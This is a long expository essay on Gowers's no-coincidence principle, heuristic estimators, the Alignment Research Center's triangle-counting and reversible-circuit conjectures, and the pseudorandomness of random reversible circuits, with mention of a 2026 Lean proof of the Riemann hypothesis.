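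The first assumption is now a theorem. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the original Riemann hypothesis and the generalised one for Dirichlet L-functions, and announced the result on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed every check, including one by an independently written program. Sutherland (2026) notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the generalised part covers only Dirichlet L-functions, but those are the ones that matter for Chebyshev's bias.

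Part of the 1994 result therefore no longer depends on any assumption. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the lead of the 4k + 3 primes has a definite long-run distribution with a positive average. The claim that these primes are ahead about 99.6% of the time on that scale still needs the second assumption, that the frequencies are linearly independent, which the new proof doesn't address. That assumption is itself a presumption of independence, because it implies that the waves combine in the long run as independent random waves would.

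Mathematicians had a convincing reason for Chebyshev's bias long before they had a proof. The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof, but few people, if any, could yet say why it is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function, but it still relies on thirteen unproved statements.

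### Is this only induction?

Gowers's principle differs from ordinary induction, though a sceptic might equate the two. Induction leads us to expect that the digits of π will go on looking random because they have looked random so far. Gowers's principle is only that a surprising pattern has a reason, which doesn't imply that the pattern will continue. The two can lead to opposite conclusions.

For example, li(x) was higher than π(x) in ten billion billion cases. By induction, this would suggest that it always is, whereas by Gowers's principle it suggests that something is making li(x) too high. Once we know that the squares are the cause, we can compare the size of their effect with the size of the waves and see that li(x) may not always be higher. The same comparison gives the right answer for Pólya's conjecture, which held for 906 million numbers. In 1942, long before anyone found a counterexample,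 Albert Ingham showed that the conjecture must fail if the frequencies of the waves are linearly independent.

Induction also needs some way of choosing which pattern to continue. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and people have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Gowers considers a rival conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes except the powers of 2^1,000,000,000, which never are. The checks fit both conjectures equally well, because these powers are far too large for anyone to have tested.

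Gowers's principle separates Goldbach's conjecture from its rival. If primes behave like random numbers apart from their known regularities, a huge even number should be a sum of two primes in an enormous number of ways. Goldbach's conjecture could then be false only through an outrageous coincidence, whereas the rival needs such a coincidence to be true. The best evidence for Goldbach's conjecture is therefore that the random model correctly predicts the number of ways, rather than that the checks succeeded. For instance, the model predicts that even multiples of 3 have about twice as many as other even numbers of similar size.

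The objection has some force against the principle itself, because Gowers bases the principle on mathematical experience. We believe that the next outrageous coincidence will have a reason because so many earlier ones did, but this induction from past explanations could fail. It also doesn't give Gowers a precise account of what makes a coincidence outrageous, and the counting rule in the previous section only partly fills that gap.

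### Estimates that new arguments can revise

To turn the principle into mathematics, one also has to say what a reason is and how it should change an estimate. Christiano and colleagues try to do this with what they call a heuristic estimator. A small circuit shows what they want:

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each of the two inner gates outputs 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If we presume that the two gates are independent, the whole circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

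Then someone points out that both gates read x₂. The circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, which is one of the eight possible combinations, so the estimate rises to 1/8. If the second gate read the opposite of x₂ instead, the default estimate would still be 1/16, but the right answer would be zero, because the two gates could never both output 1. Noticing a shared input can therefore raise or lower an estimate. A large circuit has too many such connections to follow them all, and methods such as cumulant propagation, discussed later, track only some of them.

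We could also have found 1/8 by running the circuit on random inputs, without noticing the shared wire. Christiano and colleagues distinguish their method from such experiments because it gives a reason why the answer should be right. Their method also works where experiments are impractical. For example, SHA-256 is a widely used function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Testing whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros could require trying up to about 10⁷⁷ inputs. If we presume that the outputs behave independently, the probability that at least one is all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

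A heuristic estimator is a fast program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It gives an estimate even with no arguments, whereas a proof checker needs a complete proof. The estimator takes a set of arguments because one is rarely decisive. If Alice points out something that raises the estimate and Bob points out something that lowers it, the program has to combine the two.

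Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that a proof that a quantity is at least zero can stop the estimate from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments leave its estimates unchanged.
- So does repeating or reordering the arguments.
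- It multiplies its estimates of two quantities when no argument gives a reason to think they are related.

They know of no estimator that has all six. One obvious candidate, which accepts only proofs of upper and lower limits and guesses the midpoint, fails when A and B are two bits with such complicated definitions that nobody can prove anything about them. For each of the four possible combinations of A and B, the best provable limits on its probability are 0 and 1, so the estimator guesses 1/2. The four guesses add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

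Christiano and colleagues do not expect any estimator to get closer to the truth with every valid argument, though that would also be desirable. For example, the crude estimate for twin primes is too low, and the full correction multiplies it by 1.32. Someone who notices only that x + 2 must be odd will double the estimate, which leaves it further from the truth than before. The observation about odd numbers is valid, but it gives the right correction only when combined with the observations about 3, 5 and the other primes.

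This lets someone mislead an estimator by choosing which true facts to mention. Christiano and colleagues therefore pose as their main open problem whether any estimator can accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones. They think convincing arguments are common. After sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they judged that they could find one for more than three-quarters of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

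Later work has added requirements without finding an estimator that meets them all. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studied the problem for Boolean circuits, focusing on sums and respect for proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict. It also restates Gowers's principle as the claim that, for every mathematical expression, some heuristic argument adequately explains it to the estimator. A precise version would need both a satisfactory estimator and a definition of "adequately".

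## Counting triangles, where the principle can be proved

Before turning to circuits, ARC tried the no-coincidence principle on a much simpler kind of object. In this simpler setting, one can state and prove a version of the principle without a general theory of reasons. Jacob Hilton described the attempt in a comment on ARC's post about the principle.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. Hilton's graphs have three groups of n vertices, and edges only join vertices in different groups. Each of the 3n² possible edges is present independently with probability p, where p is about 1/√n. A triangle is three vertices, one from each group, all joined to one another.

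When n = 10,000 and p = 0.01, the graph has about three million edges, and each vertex has about 100 neighbours in each of the other two groups. There are 10¹² ways to choose one vertex from each group, and each choice gives a triangle with probability one in a million, so we expect about a million triangles, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. Much of this variation comes from the number of edges, since each extra edge adds one triangle on average.

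### How many triangles would be outrageous?

In general, the mean and the variance both grow in proportion to n^1.5. Hilton counts a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it has at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number. That is more than n standard deviations above the mean. Hilton's counting rule, applied here to graphs instead of formulas, is to multiply the probability of such a count by the number of possible graphs, 2^(3n²). If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, the result would tend to zero as n grows.

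For n = 10,000, n^1.75 is ten million, or about 4,500 standard deviations above the mean. Constant factors still matter at this size, and the bell-curve probability only becomes small enough to offset the number of graphs at about 42 million triangles. As n grows, n^ε eventually exceeds any constant. Counts far above the threshold are possible, because a graph with m edges can have up to about m^1.5 triangles, or about five billion for three million edges. *Testable algorithms for approximately counting edges and triangles in sublinear time and space* (2025) uses this limit.

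ARC's proposition is that for every ε > 0 there is a linear-time verifier, which receives the graph as a list of edges together with an advice string, such that:

- for every graph with at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, if n is large enough, the verifier accepts some advice string whose length is linear in the number of edges;
- for a random graph, the probability that the verifier accepts any advice string at all tends to zero as n grows.

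Linear time means that the number of steps is at most a constant times the length of the input. Without this limit the proposition would be trivial, since a polynomial-time verifier could ignore the advice and count the triangles itself. It could take each vertex in the first group and check every pair of its neighbours, one from each of the other two groups, for an edge. This takes about 10,000 × 100 × 100 = 100 million checks, or n² in general, whereas the list of edges has three million entries, or on the order of n^1.5.

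In the notes *refuting NCP*, Westover calls Hilton's use of this distinction "kind of questionable". A computer could count the triangles in a graph of this size in seconds, so the advice saves much less work here than it would for a circuit with 10⁶⁰ inputs to check.

### Naming one vertex

Westover calls Hilton's proof a "pigeon argument", which suggests the pigeonhole principle: if we share many items among a few boxes, some box must receive at least the average number. An argument of this kind does prove the proposition.

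Suppose a graph with n = 10,000 has ten million triangles. Each triangle contains exactly one vertex from the first group, so some vertex in that group belongs to at least 1,000 triangles. The advice is the name of that vertex. The verifier marks its neighbours, then reads the list of edges and counts those that join a marked vertex in the second group to a marked vertex in the third. Each such edge completes a triangle, so the verifier finds at least 1,000 triangles in linear time.

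In a random graph, a vertex has about 100 × 100 pairs of neighbours in the other two groups, and each pair is joined with probability 0.01. The vertex therefore belongs to about 100 triangles. The chance that any of the 10,000 vertices belongs to more than 300 is far below one in a million, so a verifier that requires 1,000 will almost certainly reject, whatever advice it receives.

For general n, the named vertex belongs to at least n^(0.75+ε) triangles, compared with about √n in a random graph. This is more than the proposition requires. Even at n = 10,000, the argument works for any graph with more than three million triangles, a number well below Hilton's threshold.

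### What the excess looks like

We could add nine million triangles to a random graph of this size in two simple ways. The first is to choose 208 vertices in each group and join each one to all the chosen vertices in the other groups, which creates 208³ triangles using about 130,000 edges. The second is to choose nine vertices in one group as hubs and join each to all 20,000 vertices in the other groups. This takes about 180,000 edges, and every edge between those other groups then forms a triangle with each hub.

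These are also the forms that a large excess usually takes. *Upper tail large deviations of regular subgraph counts in sparse random regular graphs* (2026) includes a theorem about ordinary random graphs, without the three groups, for a range of edge probabilities. If such a graph has some fixed percentage more triangles than expected, it almost certainly contains either a dense cluster or a set of hubs.

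The bell curve therefore greatly underestimates the true probability of ten million triangles. It gives about 1 in 10^4,400,000, but the probability that some set of 208 vertices per group is completely joined up is roughly 1 in 10^258,000. This doesn't undermine the proposition, because the bell curve serves as the default estimate, and the graphs that occur far more often than it predicts are the ones with a structure we can point to.

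But the proposition covers every graph with enough triangles, including ones that a random process would almost never produce. Suppose we divide each group of 10,000 vertices into 100 blocks of 100, match the blocks across the three groups, and join every vertex to all the vertices in the two matching blocks. Each vertex has exactly 100 neighbours in each of the other groups, so the degrees (the numbers of neighbours) look ordinary. Yet the graph has 100 × 100³ = 100 million triangles, a hundred times the expected number.

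Every vertex in this graph belongs to 10,000 triangles, so naming any one vertex is enough to satisfy the verifier. But that hardly explains the 99.99% of triangles that don't contain that vertex. A full explanation would say which block each vertex is in, which would also be short, at 30,000 labels for three million edges. The proposition doesn't require this, because the advice only has to show the verifier something that random graphs lack.

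### The triangle count as a trace

Hilton's hint for extending the result from triangles to polygons is to write the count as the trace of a product of matrices. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the trace of a square matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal. Standard facts about random matrices are enough to turn this hint into a proof, though ARC may have proved the result differently.

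Let A be the matrix with a row for each vertex in the first group and a column for each vertex in the second. An entry is 1 if the two vertices are joined and 0 if they are not. Let B record the edges between the second and third groups in the same way, and C those between the third and first. Then

number of triangles = tr(ABC) = the sum of A(x,y) × B(y,z) × C(z,x) over all choices of x, y and z,

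because each product is 1 when the three vertices form a triangle and 0 otherwise.

Let A′, B′ and C′ be the matrices we get by subtracting the average entry, p, from every entry of A, B and C. If J is the all-ones matrix, then A = pJ + A′, and similarly for B and C. Multiplying out tr(ABC) gives eight terms. Seven contain at least one J, and we can compute them from the degrees alone. The largest is p³n³, the default estimate of a million. The verifier adds these seven terms in a single pass through the edges and accepts immediately if the total, or the number of edges, is far too high for a random graph.

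If the degrees look ordinary, any large excess must be in the eighth term, tr(A′B′C′), which satisfies

|tr(A′B′C′)| ≤ ‖A′‖ × ‖B′‖_F × ‖C′‖_F.

Here ‖A′‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which multiplying by A′ can stretch a list of numbers. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. The Frobenius norm, ‖B′‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries of B′. The trace is at most ‖A′B′‖_F × ‖C′‖_F by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Multiplying B′ by A′ stretches each column of B′ by a factor of at most ‖A′‖, so ‖A′B′‖_F is at most ‖A′‖ × ‖B′‖_F, and the inequality follows.

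In our example, B′ has about a million entries equal to 0.99 and 99 million equal to −0.01. Their squares add up to 990,000, and the same is true of C′, so the product of the two Frobenius norms is about 990,000. If ε is 0.1, the threshold is about 25 million triangles. The degrees account for about a million of those, which leaves 24 million for the eighth term, so A′ must stretch some list by a factor of at least 24. For a random graph, the largest factor is about 2√(np), which is 20 here.

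The general calculation also gives Hilton's exponent. The product of the Frobenius norms is about n^1.5, so an excess of n^(1.75+ε) requires a stretch of at least about n^(0.25+ε). For large enough n, this is more than the stretch of a random graph, which only reaches a constant times n^0.25.

The advice is the list that A′ stretches the most, together with the direction of the result. These are the top singular vectors of A′, and the stretching factor is its largest singular value. The vectors give each vertex in the first two groups a score, with the squares of the scores in each group adding up to 1. For every edge between the two groups, the verifier multiplies the scores at its ends. It adds up the products, then subtracts p times the total score of the first group times the total score of the second. This gives the stretching factor without writing out the 100 million entries of A′.

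In the graph made of blocks, for example, we can give a score of 0.1 to each vertex in one block of the first group and its matching block in the second, and zero to all the others. The 10,000 edges between the two blocks contribute 0.01 each, or 100 in all. The subtraction removes 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, which leaves 99, nearly five times what a random graph can reach.

No choice of scores can give more than the operator norm, so a single bound on the norm rules out all false advice. *Singularity of sparse Bernoulli matrices* (2020) shows that the probability of the norm exceeding a constant multiple of √(np) shrinks exponentially as np grows. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a bound with an explicit constant. In our example, this bound is about 40 plus a smaller term, so at n = 10,000 the fully proved version of the argument needs somewhat more than 40 million triangles.

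Rounding each score to a few dozen bits does not noticeably change the result. There are only 20,000 scores, so the advice is much shorter than the list of three million edges.

### A verifier that can toss coins

The proposition would be less interesting if the verifier could make random choices. *Approximately Counting Triangles in Sublinear Time* (2015) describes a randomised algorithm that estimates the number of triangles, t, in about n/t^(1/3) + m^1.5/t steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy. For ten million triangles in our example, that is several hundred steps, multiplied by those factors. In general it is about √n, far less than the time needed to read the graph. The algorithm must be able to look up a vertex's neighbours directly, but it would need no advice for a graph with this many triangles. The Alignment Research Center later dropped an early version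 of its circuit conjecture partly because sampling could replace the advice in a similar way.

A verifier that uses both random choices and advice can check the exact number of triangles. *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams* (2014) gives a method that uses constant time per edge and a proof of about n log n bits. Such a verifier would almost never accept a false count for any graph, random or not, so it would not need the allowance that lets ARC's verifiers wrongly accept some structured objects.

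### Polygons and permanents

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended ARC's result to polygons with any fixed number of sides, k. The graph has k groups of n vertices arranged in a cycle, with edges only between neighbouring groups, and the number of polygons is the trace of a product of k matrices. The advice can still be the name of one vertex. The verifier starts at that vertex and follows the edges from group to group, counting the paths that reach each vertex, until it returns to the start. This takes one pass through each set of edges.

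Vaintrob and Bhatt also extended the result to permanents. To find the permanent of an n × n matrix, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all such choices. The matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has permanent ad + bc and determinant ad − bc. A computer can find determinants quickly even for large matrices, but computing permanents is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. We therefore can't expect a polynomial-time verifier to calculate the permanent itself.

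Hilton's comment reports this extension without stating it exactly or proving it, but one way to find short advice is to use operator norms. Vaintrob's introduction, *permanents much more than you wanted to know*, gives a formula for the permanent as an average over all lists of n plus and minus signs. For each list, we multiply the matrix by the list, multiply the n resulting numbers together, and attach a sign. The squares of those n numbers add up to at most n‖A‖², so their product is at most ‖A‖ⁿ. The permanent is an average of these signed products, so it is also at most ‖A‖ⁿ.

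A 100 × 100 matrix of random plus and minus ones has an operator norm of about 20. A permanent well above 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) would therefore force an unusually large norm, and the singular vectors would again be short advice. Permanents that large are possible, since the all-ones matrix has one of about 10¹⁵⁸. But a typical random matrix has a permanent of about 10⁷⁹, and this simple argument yields no advice for surprising values between 10⁷⁹ and 10¹³⁰.

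### Why ARC moved on

Hilton says the principle turned out to be true for triangles "for a relatively uninteresting reason", and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concluded that neither polygons nor permanents were rich enough to produce an interesting version of it. ARC later returned to permanents for a different purpose. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* presents methods meant to compete with random sampling on estimation problems, including the permanents of random matrices.

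For triangle counting, one kind of advice works for every graph. If a graph has too many triangles, some vertex is in too many of them, however they are arranged, so the verifier can be designed in advance to check for this. A circuit can carry out any computation, so there is no obvious single property to check.

Westover notes another difference, writing that a related version of the triangle problem "has NP vibes not coNP vibes". We can exhibit an excess of triangles, whereas ARC's circuit conjecture concerns the absence of any input that behaves in a certain way. The corresponding absence here would be a graph with no triangles. But at n = 10,000 such a graph's triangle count is only about 500 standard deviations below the mean. In general the shortfall is about n^0.75 standard deviations, so it never reaches Hilton's threshold for an outrageous coincidence.

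Vaintrob came to see more value in simple settings. After about three months at ARC and a period as a critic of its agenda, Vaintrob wrote *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, which recommends spending less effort on universal questions of logic and cryptography and more on studying particular systems closely.

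## The conjecture for reversible circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned from triangles to circuits because circuits can express far more of mathematics. It gives the example of a circuit that takes five numbers, k, p, q, a and b, and outputs 1 if p + q = 2k and a × b equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture then becomes a statement about which inputs make this circuit output 1.

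The computational no-coincidence conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n wires, where n can be any whole number. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that receives a circuit C and an advice string and meets two conditions:

- If C has P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
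- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

A single V must work for circuits of all sizes, though the advice can be different for each circuit. The first condition requires V to accept every circuit that has P when given the right advice, even if only one circuit in a trillion trillion has P. The second condition allows exceptions for 1% of circuits, but V must reject the other 99% whatever the advice. We can think of the advice as coming from an advocate who wants V to accept and will use any misleading argument that works.

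"Polynomial" leaves the constants open, so no single circuit could refute the conjecture. If one circuit with P had no short explanation, we could build the answer for that circuit into V. A refutation would need infinitely many circuits of increasing size. ARC believes the advice can probably be much shorter than the conjecture allows, with a length proportional to the size of the circuit, apart from logarithmic factors.

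The smallest case is n = 1, where the circuit has three wires and permutes the eight strings from 000 to 111. To have P, the circuit must send the four strings that end in 0 to the four that end in 1. Of the 40,320 permutations of eight strings, 4! × 4! = 576 do this, or 1 in 70. All 576 share a simple feature, which is that they flip the last bit of every input.

### The chance of having P

For larger n, P becomes extremely unlikely by default. Take n = 10, as in the bit-flipping circuit with 30 wires. If a circuit of this size behaved like a random permutation, each of the 2²⁰ inputs ending in ten zeros would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

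(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024) ≈ 10^(−445).

In general there are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P. If the outputs were independent, P would hold with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ). Since (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) is about 1/e, this probability is about e^(−2ⁿ). The outputs aren't independent, because a permutation can't give the same output twice, but accounting for this only divides the estimate by about e.

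Increasing n by one therefore squares a probability that is already tiny. The number of circuits also grows with n, but much more slowly. That number depends on which circuits are allowed. ARC suggests a distribution in which a random circuit has n² layers, each with n gates. Each layer divides the 3n wires at random into groups of three and applies to each group a gate chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates on three wires.

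ARC did not publish a count, but simple arithmetic gives one. There are (3n)! ÷ (6ⁿ × n!) ways to sort the wires into groups and 40,320ⁿ ways to choose the gates, so the number of circuits is

[(3n)! ÷ (6ⁿ × n!) × 40,320ⁿ]^(n²).

Multiplying this by e^(−2ⁿ) gives the number of circuits we should expect to have P by chance.

| n | Wires | Gates | Number of circuits | Default chance of P | Circuits expected to have P by chance |
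|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 10^6,414 | 10^(−445) | 10^5,969 |
| 15 | 45 | 3,375 | 10^22,809 | 10^(−14,231) | 10^8,578 |
| 16 | 48 | 4,096 | 10^27,907 | 10^(−28,462) | 10^(−555) |
| 20 | 60 | 8,000 | 10^56,033 | 10^(−455,391) | 10^(−399,358) |

The expected number falls below one at n = 16. Counting the order of the three wires entering each gate would move this to n = 17, but it would count the same circuit several times, because the 40,320 gates already include every reordering.

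Below n = 16, enormous numbers of circuits should have P by luck alone. This doesn't threaten the conjecture, because V can check these small cases by brute force. At n = 15 it would have to check about a billion inputs, a fixed amount of work however large the other circuits get. From n = 16 onwards, under Hilton's counting rule, any circuit with P needs a reason.

### Circuits that do have P

The default estimate can differ from the true share of random circuits that have P. ARC gives the example of the circuit that flips every bit, which has P for every n. When n = 16, there are only 10^27,907 circuits, so a single one with P makes the true share at least 10^(−27,907), which is larger than the estimate of 10^(−28,462).

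Many other circuits have P for a similar reason. Suppose each gate on the last wire either never changes that wire's bit or always flips it, whatever the other two bits are. If the number of flips is odd, an input ending in 0 always gives an output ending in 1, so the circuit has P. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 1,152 (1 in 35) act on a given wire in one of these two ways. The wire passes through n² gates, so the chance that they all act this way is 1 in 35^(n²), and in half of these cases the number of flips is odd. The same argument applies to each of the last n wires. For n = 16, this gives about 1 circuit in 10^394, which is vastly more than the default estimate.

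A verifier can easily check this kind of structure. The advice is the index of the wire, and V looks at each gate on that wire and counts the flips. V would almost never accept a random circuit on these grounds, because almost none have such a wire. If this were the only way for a large circuit to have P, the conjecture would be true. The difficulty is that one verifier has to cover every possible reason for a circuit to have P.

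V has to accept some reasons that don't guarantee P. ARC describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and acts on the other 2n with no visible structure. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and they differ only in their first twenty bits. The first ten bits don't affect the rest, so only 1,024 cases matter. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%.

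Observing that the circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged therefore raises the estimated probability that it has P from e^(−2ⁿ) to 37%. V must accept all the circuits of this kind that have P. If nothing else distinguishes them from the 63% that lack P, V must accept those too. An input that breaks the rule would prove that a circuit lacks P, but the advocate will not supply one, and V would need about 2ⁿ attempts to find one by trial and error. V can make these mistakes and still satisfy the conjecture because hardly any random circuit leaves n of its bits unchanged.

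### Why 99%?

ARC chose 99% mainly for simplicity, and suspected that the second condition would still hold for all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. The closer the figure is to 100%, the fewer circuits V may accept merely because they look unusual, and the more carefully V has to check whether the unusual feature could produce P. At 100%, the conjecture would mean that NP equals coNP.

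*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a forum post written in response, tries to raise the figure by running V twice. It translates any circuit C into a second circuit, which lacks P exactly when V could wrongly accept C. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both circuits. If C has P, so does the second circuit, and V accepts both when given the right advice. If V could wrongly accept C, the second circuit lacks P, so V may reject it. Repeating the process can bring the figure as close to 100% as we like, although the advice and the running time may grow very quickly.

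The argument needs the extra assumption that V catches some fixed share of the mistakes each time. This could fail if the translation always produced circuits with misleading structure. ARC replied that the stronger conjecture seemed plausible, but that it saw no reason why the assumption should be true.

The same post applies the second condition only to random circuits that lack P. Hilton answered that the restriction makes no difference as long as the share of random circuits with P tends to zero as n grows. If the share didn't tend to zero, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

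### Two versions that failed

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried two simpler statements before this one and explains what went wrong with each. The first was about ordinary circuits with n input bits and a single output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. But V could recognise such circuits without any advice, by running the circuit on a few inputs and accepting if every output was 1. If random circuits behaved like random functions, seven inputs would be enough, because a random function outputs 1 on all seven with probability 1/128, which is less than 1%.

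Random circuits of this kind don't behave like random functions either. When gates such as AND and OR are arranged at random in many layers, the circuit usually gives the same output for every input, because ordinary gates lose information. Once two inputs produce the same values on all the wires in some layer, they produce the same values in every later layer. More inputs merge in this way as the layers continue, until hardly any differences are left, so it is not at all surprising for such a circuit to always output 1.

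The second version used circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs, and the property was never outputting all zeros. The default chance of this is again about e^(−2ⁿ). Running the circuit on a few inputs no longer helps, because even a circuit without the property gives all zeros only about once in 2ⁿ tries, or about once in 10³⁰ when n is 100.

But deep random circuits still tend to give a constant output. A constant 100-bit output is very unlikely to be all zeros, so nearly every deep random circuit would have the property. V would then have to accept nearly all random circuits under the first condition and reject 99% of them under the second.

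Reversible circuits keep the good part of the second version. A reversible circuit with 3n wires computes a function from 2n bits to n bits if we use only inputs that end in n zeros and look only at the last n bits of each output. Its gates never send two different inputs to the same output, so the circuit can't drift towards a constant. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues describe the same advantage in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*. They write that adding random gates to a reversible circuit plausibly makes its behaviour more random, whereas ordinary circuits don't appear to have a natural distribution with this property.

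The choice of reversible gates also matters. A Toffoli gate flips a bit only when two other bits are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output. Both strings end in n zeros, so no such circuit has P. A verifier that rejected everything would then satisfy both conditions, making the conjecture trivially true. ARC's distribution avoids this because only one in eight of its gates leaves 000 unchanged.

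Someone raised this point in the discussion of the conjecture and asked how research on random reversible circuits gets around it. The research uses a wider family of gates, in which each gate changes one bit according to some function of two others. The function can be "always flip", which makes the gate a NOT gate. Some authors call all the gates in this family Toffoli gates.

ARC would revise the statement of the conjecture again if someone found a way to make this version trivial by running the circuit on cleverly chosen inputs.

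### How random is a random circuit?

The estimate for P treats a random circuit as a random permutation, which is only an approximation. When n = 16, the number of circuits has about 28,000 digits, while the number of permutations of 48-bit strings has about 4 × 10¹⁵ digits, so nearly all permutations have no circuit of this size. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely a random circuit resembles a random permutation.

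One measure is k-wise independence. Suppose we choose any k different inputs, draw a random circuit and look at the k outputs together. If the circuit were a random permutation, every list of k different outputs would be equally likely. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, call a distribution of circuits ε-approximately k-wise independent if replacing the circuit with a random permutation changes the probability of any event involving the k outputs by at most ε.

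Gowers (1996), in *An Almost m-wise Independent Random Permutation of the Cube*, was the first to prove that random reversible circuits can achieve this. It is the same Gowers whose principle inspired the conjecture. Later work has greatly reduced the number of gates needed. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds for a circuit with 100 wires and k = 4 are as follows:

- about 4 × 10¹⁶ gates from Gowers's formula, as Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, state it;
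- about 16 million gates from Brodsky and Hoory, in *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better*;
- about 40,000 gates from *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024).

*More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) lowers the number to a few thousand if a looser match, such as ε = 1/1,000, is good enough.

These proofs follow k strings through the same sequence of random gates. Each gate maps the list of strings to a new one, so the list takes a random walk, and the question is how quickly its distribution stops depending on where it started. Gay and colleagues compare this walk with a simpler process that picks a block of wires and replaces the bits on those wires with fresh random bits, independently for each string. Randomising two overlapping blocks that together cover all the wires makes every string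 completely random.

A random permutation of the bits in a large block does almost the same thing, as long as no two of the strings agree on the whole block. If two strings agree on the block, they still agree there after the permutation. But they must differ somewhere else, and gates that join the block to other wires soon separate them. The argument works even when each gate can only act on neighbouring wires. If the wires form a square grid, a depth of roughly the square root of the number of wires, counted in layers, is enough for any fixed k. A smaller power would not be enough, because a change at one corner needs about that many layers to reach the opposite corner.

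Independence of this kind already limits how likely a circuit is to have P. On average, 2ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros have outputs that also end in n zeros. If the outputs are close enough to independent in pairs, the standard deviation of this count is about 2^(n/2), the square root of the average. A circuit with P has a count of zero, which is 2^(n/2) standard deviations below the average. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can stray far from its average, puts the probability of this at no more than about 2⁻ⁿ, or about 1 in 10³⁰ when n = 100. With four-wise independence the limit falls to about 3 × 2⁻²ⁿ.

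P is therefore provably rare among the random circuits in these theorems, as Hilton required. Most of the theorems cover circuits that are built one gate at a time or whose gates join neighbouring wires. These do not exactly match ARC's layers, though it would be strange if that made much difference.

The limit is still far above e^(−2ⁿ), and k-wise independence could not have produced a number that small. The 2024 bound of 40,000 gates comes from a theorem that covers k up to roughly 2^(n/6.1) for a circuit with n wires, or about 86,000 for 100 wires. But in a circuit with 99 wires, P depends on about 7 × 10¹⁹ inputs at once.

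### What remains a conjecture

ARC relies on the stronger conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of telling the circuit from a truly random permutation, even if it can see the outputs for any polynomial number of inputs it chooses. Canetti and colleagues note that Gowers's 1996 paper only implies this conjecture, and that a later survey by Boaz Barak stated it explicitly.

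Nobody has proved it. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba describe it as still "wide open" in October 2026. A proof would be a major event in its own right, because it would imply that P and NP are different. (This P has nothing to do with property P.)

*Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) proved that some reversible circuits of polynomial size are pseudorandom, assuming that one-way functions exist. Most of cryptography depends on these functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But the circuits in this proof are carefully designed, and the proof does not show whether randomly chosen gates would work as well.

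The evidence from k-wise independence is weaker than it looks. For example, long random circuits whose gates act on only two wires can be almost perfectly three-wise independent, but they still have a simple pattern across four inputs. If the fourth input is the sum of the other three, added bit by bit without carries, then the fourth output is always the same kind of sum of the other three outputs. This is why the research uses gates on three wires.

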